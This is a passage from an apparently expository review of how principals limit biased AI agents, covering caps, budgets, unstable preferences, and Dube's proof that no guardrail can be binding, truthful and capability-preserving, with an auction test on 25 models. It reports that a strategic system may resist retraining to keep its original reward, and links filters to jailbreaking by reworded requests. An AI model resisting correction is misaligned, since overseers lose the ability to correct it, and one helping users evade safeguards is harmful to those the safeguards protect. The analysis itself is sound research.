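The theory assumes that the agent's preferences are stable. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent, but stress that a system's preferences depend on its instructions. Pinter cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter how often a model gives misaligned responses.

If the bias varies from task to task but is unrelated to the state, the principal can treat it like a bias she doesn't know. A system with no bias on half its tasks and a bias of $4 million on the other half should get a cap of about $7.2 million, compared with $8 million for a system whose bias is always $2 million.

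A varying bias weakens budgets much more, because they remove only the average bias. For the system with this bias, the loss stays at about 0.04 per decision even over many decisions.

Developers may also retrain a system to change its preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with renegotiating a contract. A strategic system may act to preserve its original reward, much as a party to a contract may refuse new terms unless compensated. They suggest that a system designed to be uncertain about its reward might instead welcome correction as information.

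### What a guardrail has to give up

A perfectly aimed limit might seem to cost nothing, because it would stop only bad actions. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that this is impossible for a certain kind of limit. In his model, a user knows what she wants and describes it to an AI system, which acts for her. A guardrail then alters the action the system has chosen. No guardrail can have all three of these properties:

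- **Binding:** an honest description does not produce the best action for her that the system could have reached.
- **Truthful:** she can't do better by giving a false description.
- **Capability-preserving:** some description still produces that best action.

The proof is that she gains by giving a false description if it leads to the best action and an honest one leads to something worse.

Suppose a user tells an AI system how much to invest. The system always tries to invest $2 million more than she asks, and a guardrail caps the investment at $8 million.

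| Amount she needs | Result of an honest request | Best result she can get | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $8 million | $7 million, by asking for $5 million | Truthful |
| $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | Binding |
| $9 million | $8 million | $8 million | Capability-preserving |

The result does not apply to the middle row. There, the cap corrects a biased system and leads it to exactly the right action, so the cap is not binding in Dube's sense. The proof also requires a single best action and a guardrail that only removes possible actions. A related result shows that the value the guardrail makes unattainable, plus what the user can gain by misleading the system, is at least what she would lose by missing the best action. With quadratic payoffs, that loss is 0.01 for an error of $1 million, as in the first and last rows.

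Dube tested the incentive on 25 models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in an auction in which the winner pays its own bid and a rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best bid is half the item's value to the client. A soft cap, which wasn't disclosed to the models, then cut the part of each bid above 40 by 60%. For an item worth 200, the cap lowered an honest client's bid from 100 to 64. To get a bid of 100, the client had to claim that the item was worth about 380.

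Seventeen models made the most profitable bid available at every reported value, which is some evidence that current systems optimise simple objectives reliably. Their clients could gain 5.8 on average by exaggerating. A hard cap of 40 removed the reason to exaggerate but reduced clients' expected payoff of 37.5 by an average of 16.2.

Where the limit acts also matters. Dube gave five of the models a list of permitted bids that included the best one. When the client was honest, four chose the best bid and GPT-4o bid too high. Telling the models the formula for the soft cap worked for only two of the five, because the other three made mistakes adjusting for it.

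A delegation set works like the list, because the agent chooses the best action within it. If the agent shares the user's aims, the user has no reason to mislead it, though she loses any better action outside the set. With a filter on finished outputs, users are more likely to gain from rephrasing their requests. Dube sees this as the incentive behind jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safety training. He imposed the cap himself, so the tests don't measure the effect of any model's real safety training. The result also counts only the user's interests, whereas a guardrail that protects other people is meant to deny some users what they want.

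### Which results survive

The table sorts the earlier results by what happens to them when each assumption fails.

| Assumption that fails | Results that survive | Results that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The limit covers everything that matters | The quantilizer's bound on expected harm, which needs no measure of impact | The cap of 1 − b, and budgets and quotas, if harm can move to whatever they omit |
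| The agent can't break the limit | The benefits of reducing the bias in training | The ally principle, and every worst-case guarantee that relies on a permitted set |
| The agent can't change the state | The worst-case loss of b² under full discretion, which holds in every state | Full discretion for an unbiased agent, and caps tied to a measure the agent can influence |
| The principal keeps to her limits | Trust regions for advice, which need no commitment | Gaps that encourage investigation, and the advantage of a cap over full discretion |
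| The agent's preferences are stable | A single cap for an uncertain bias, and intervals when the agent's trade-offs are unknown | Budgets and penalties that cancel a constant bias |
| A well-aimed limit costs nothing | Delegation sets from which a loyal agent picks the best permitted action | Filters that block an honest request but let a reworded one through |
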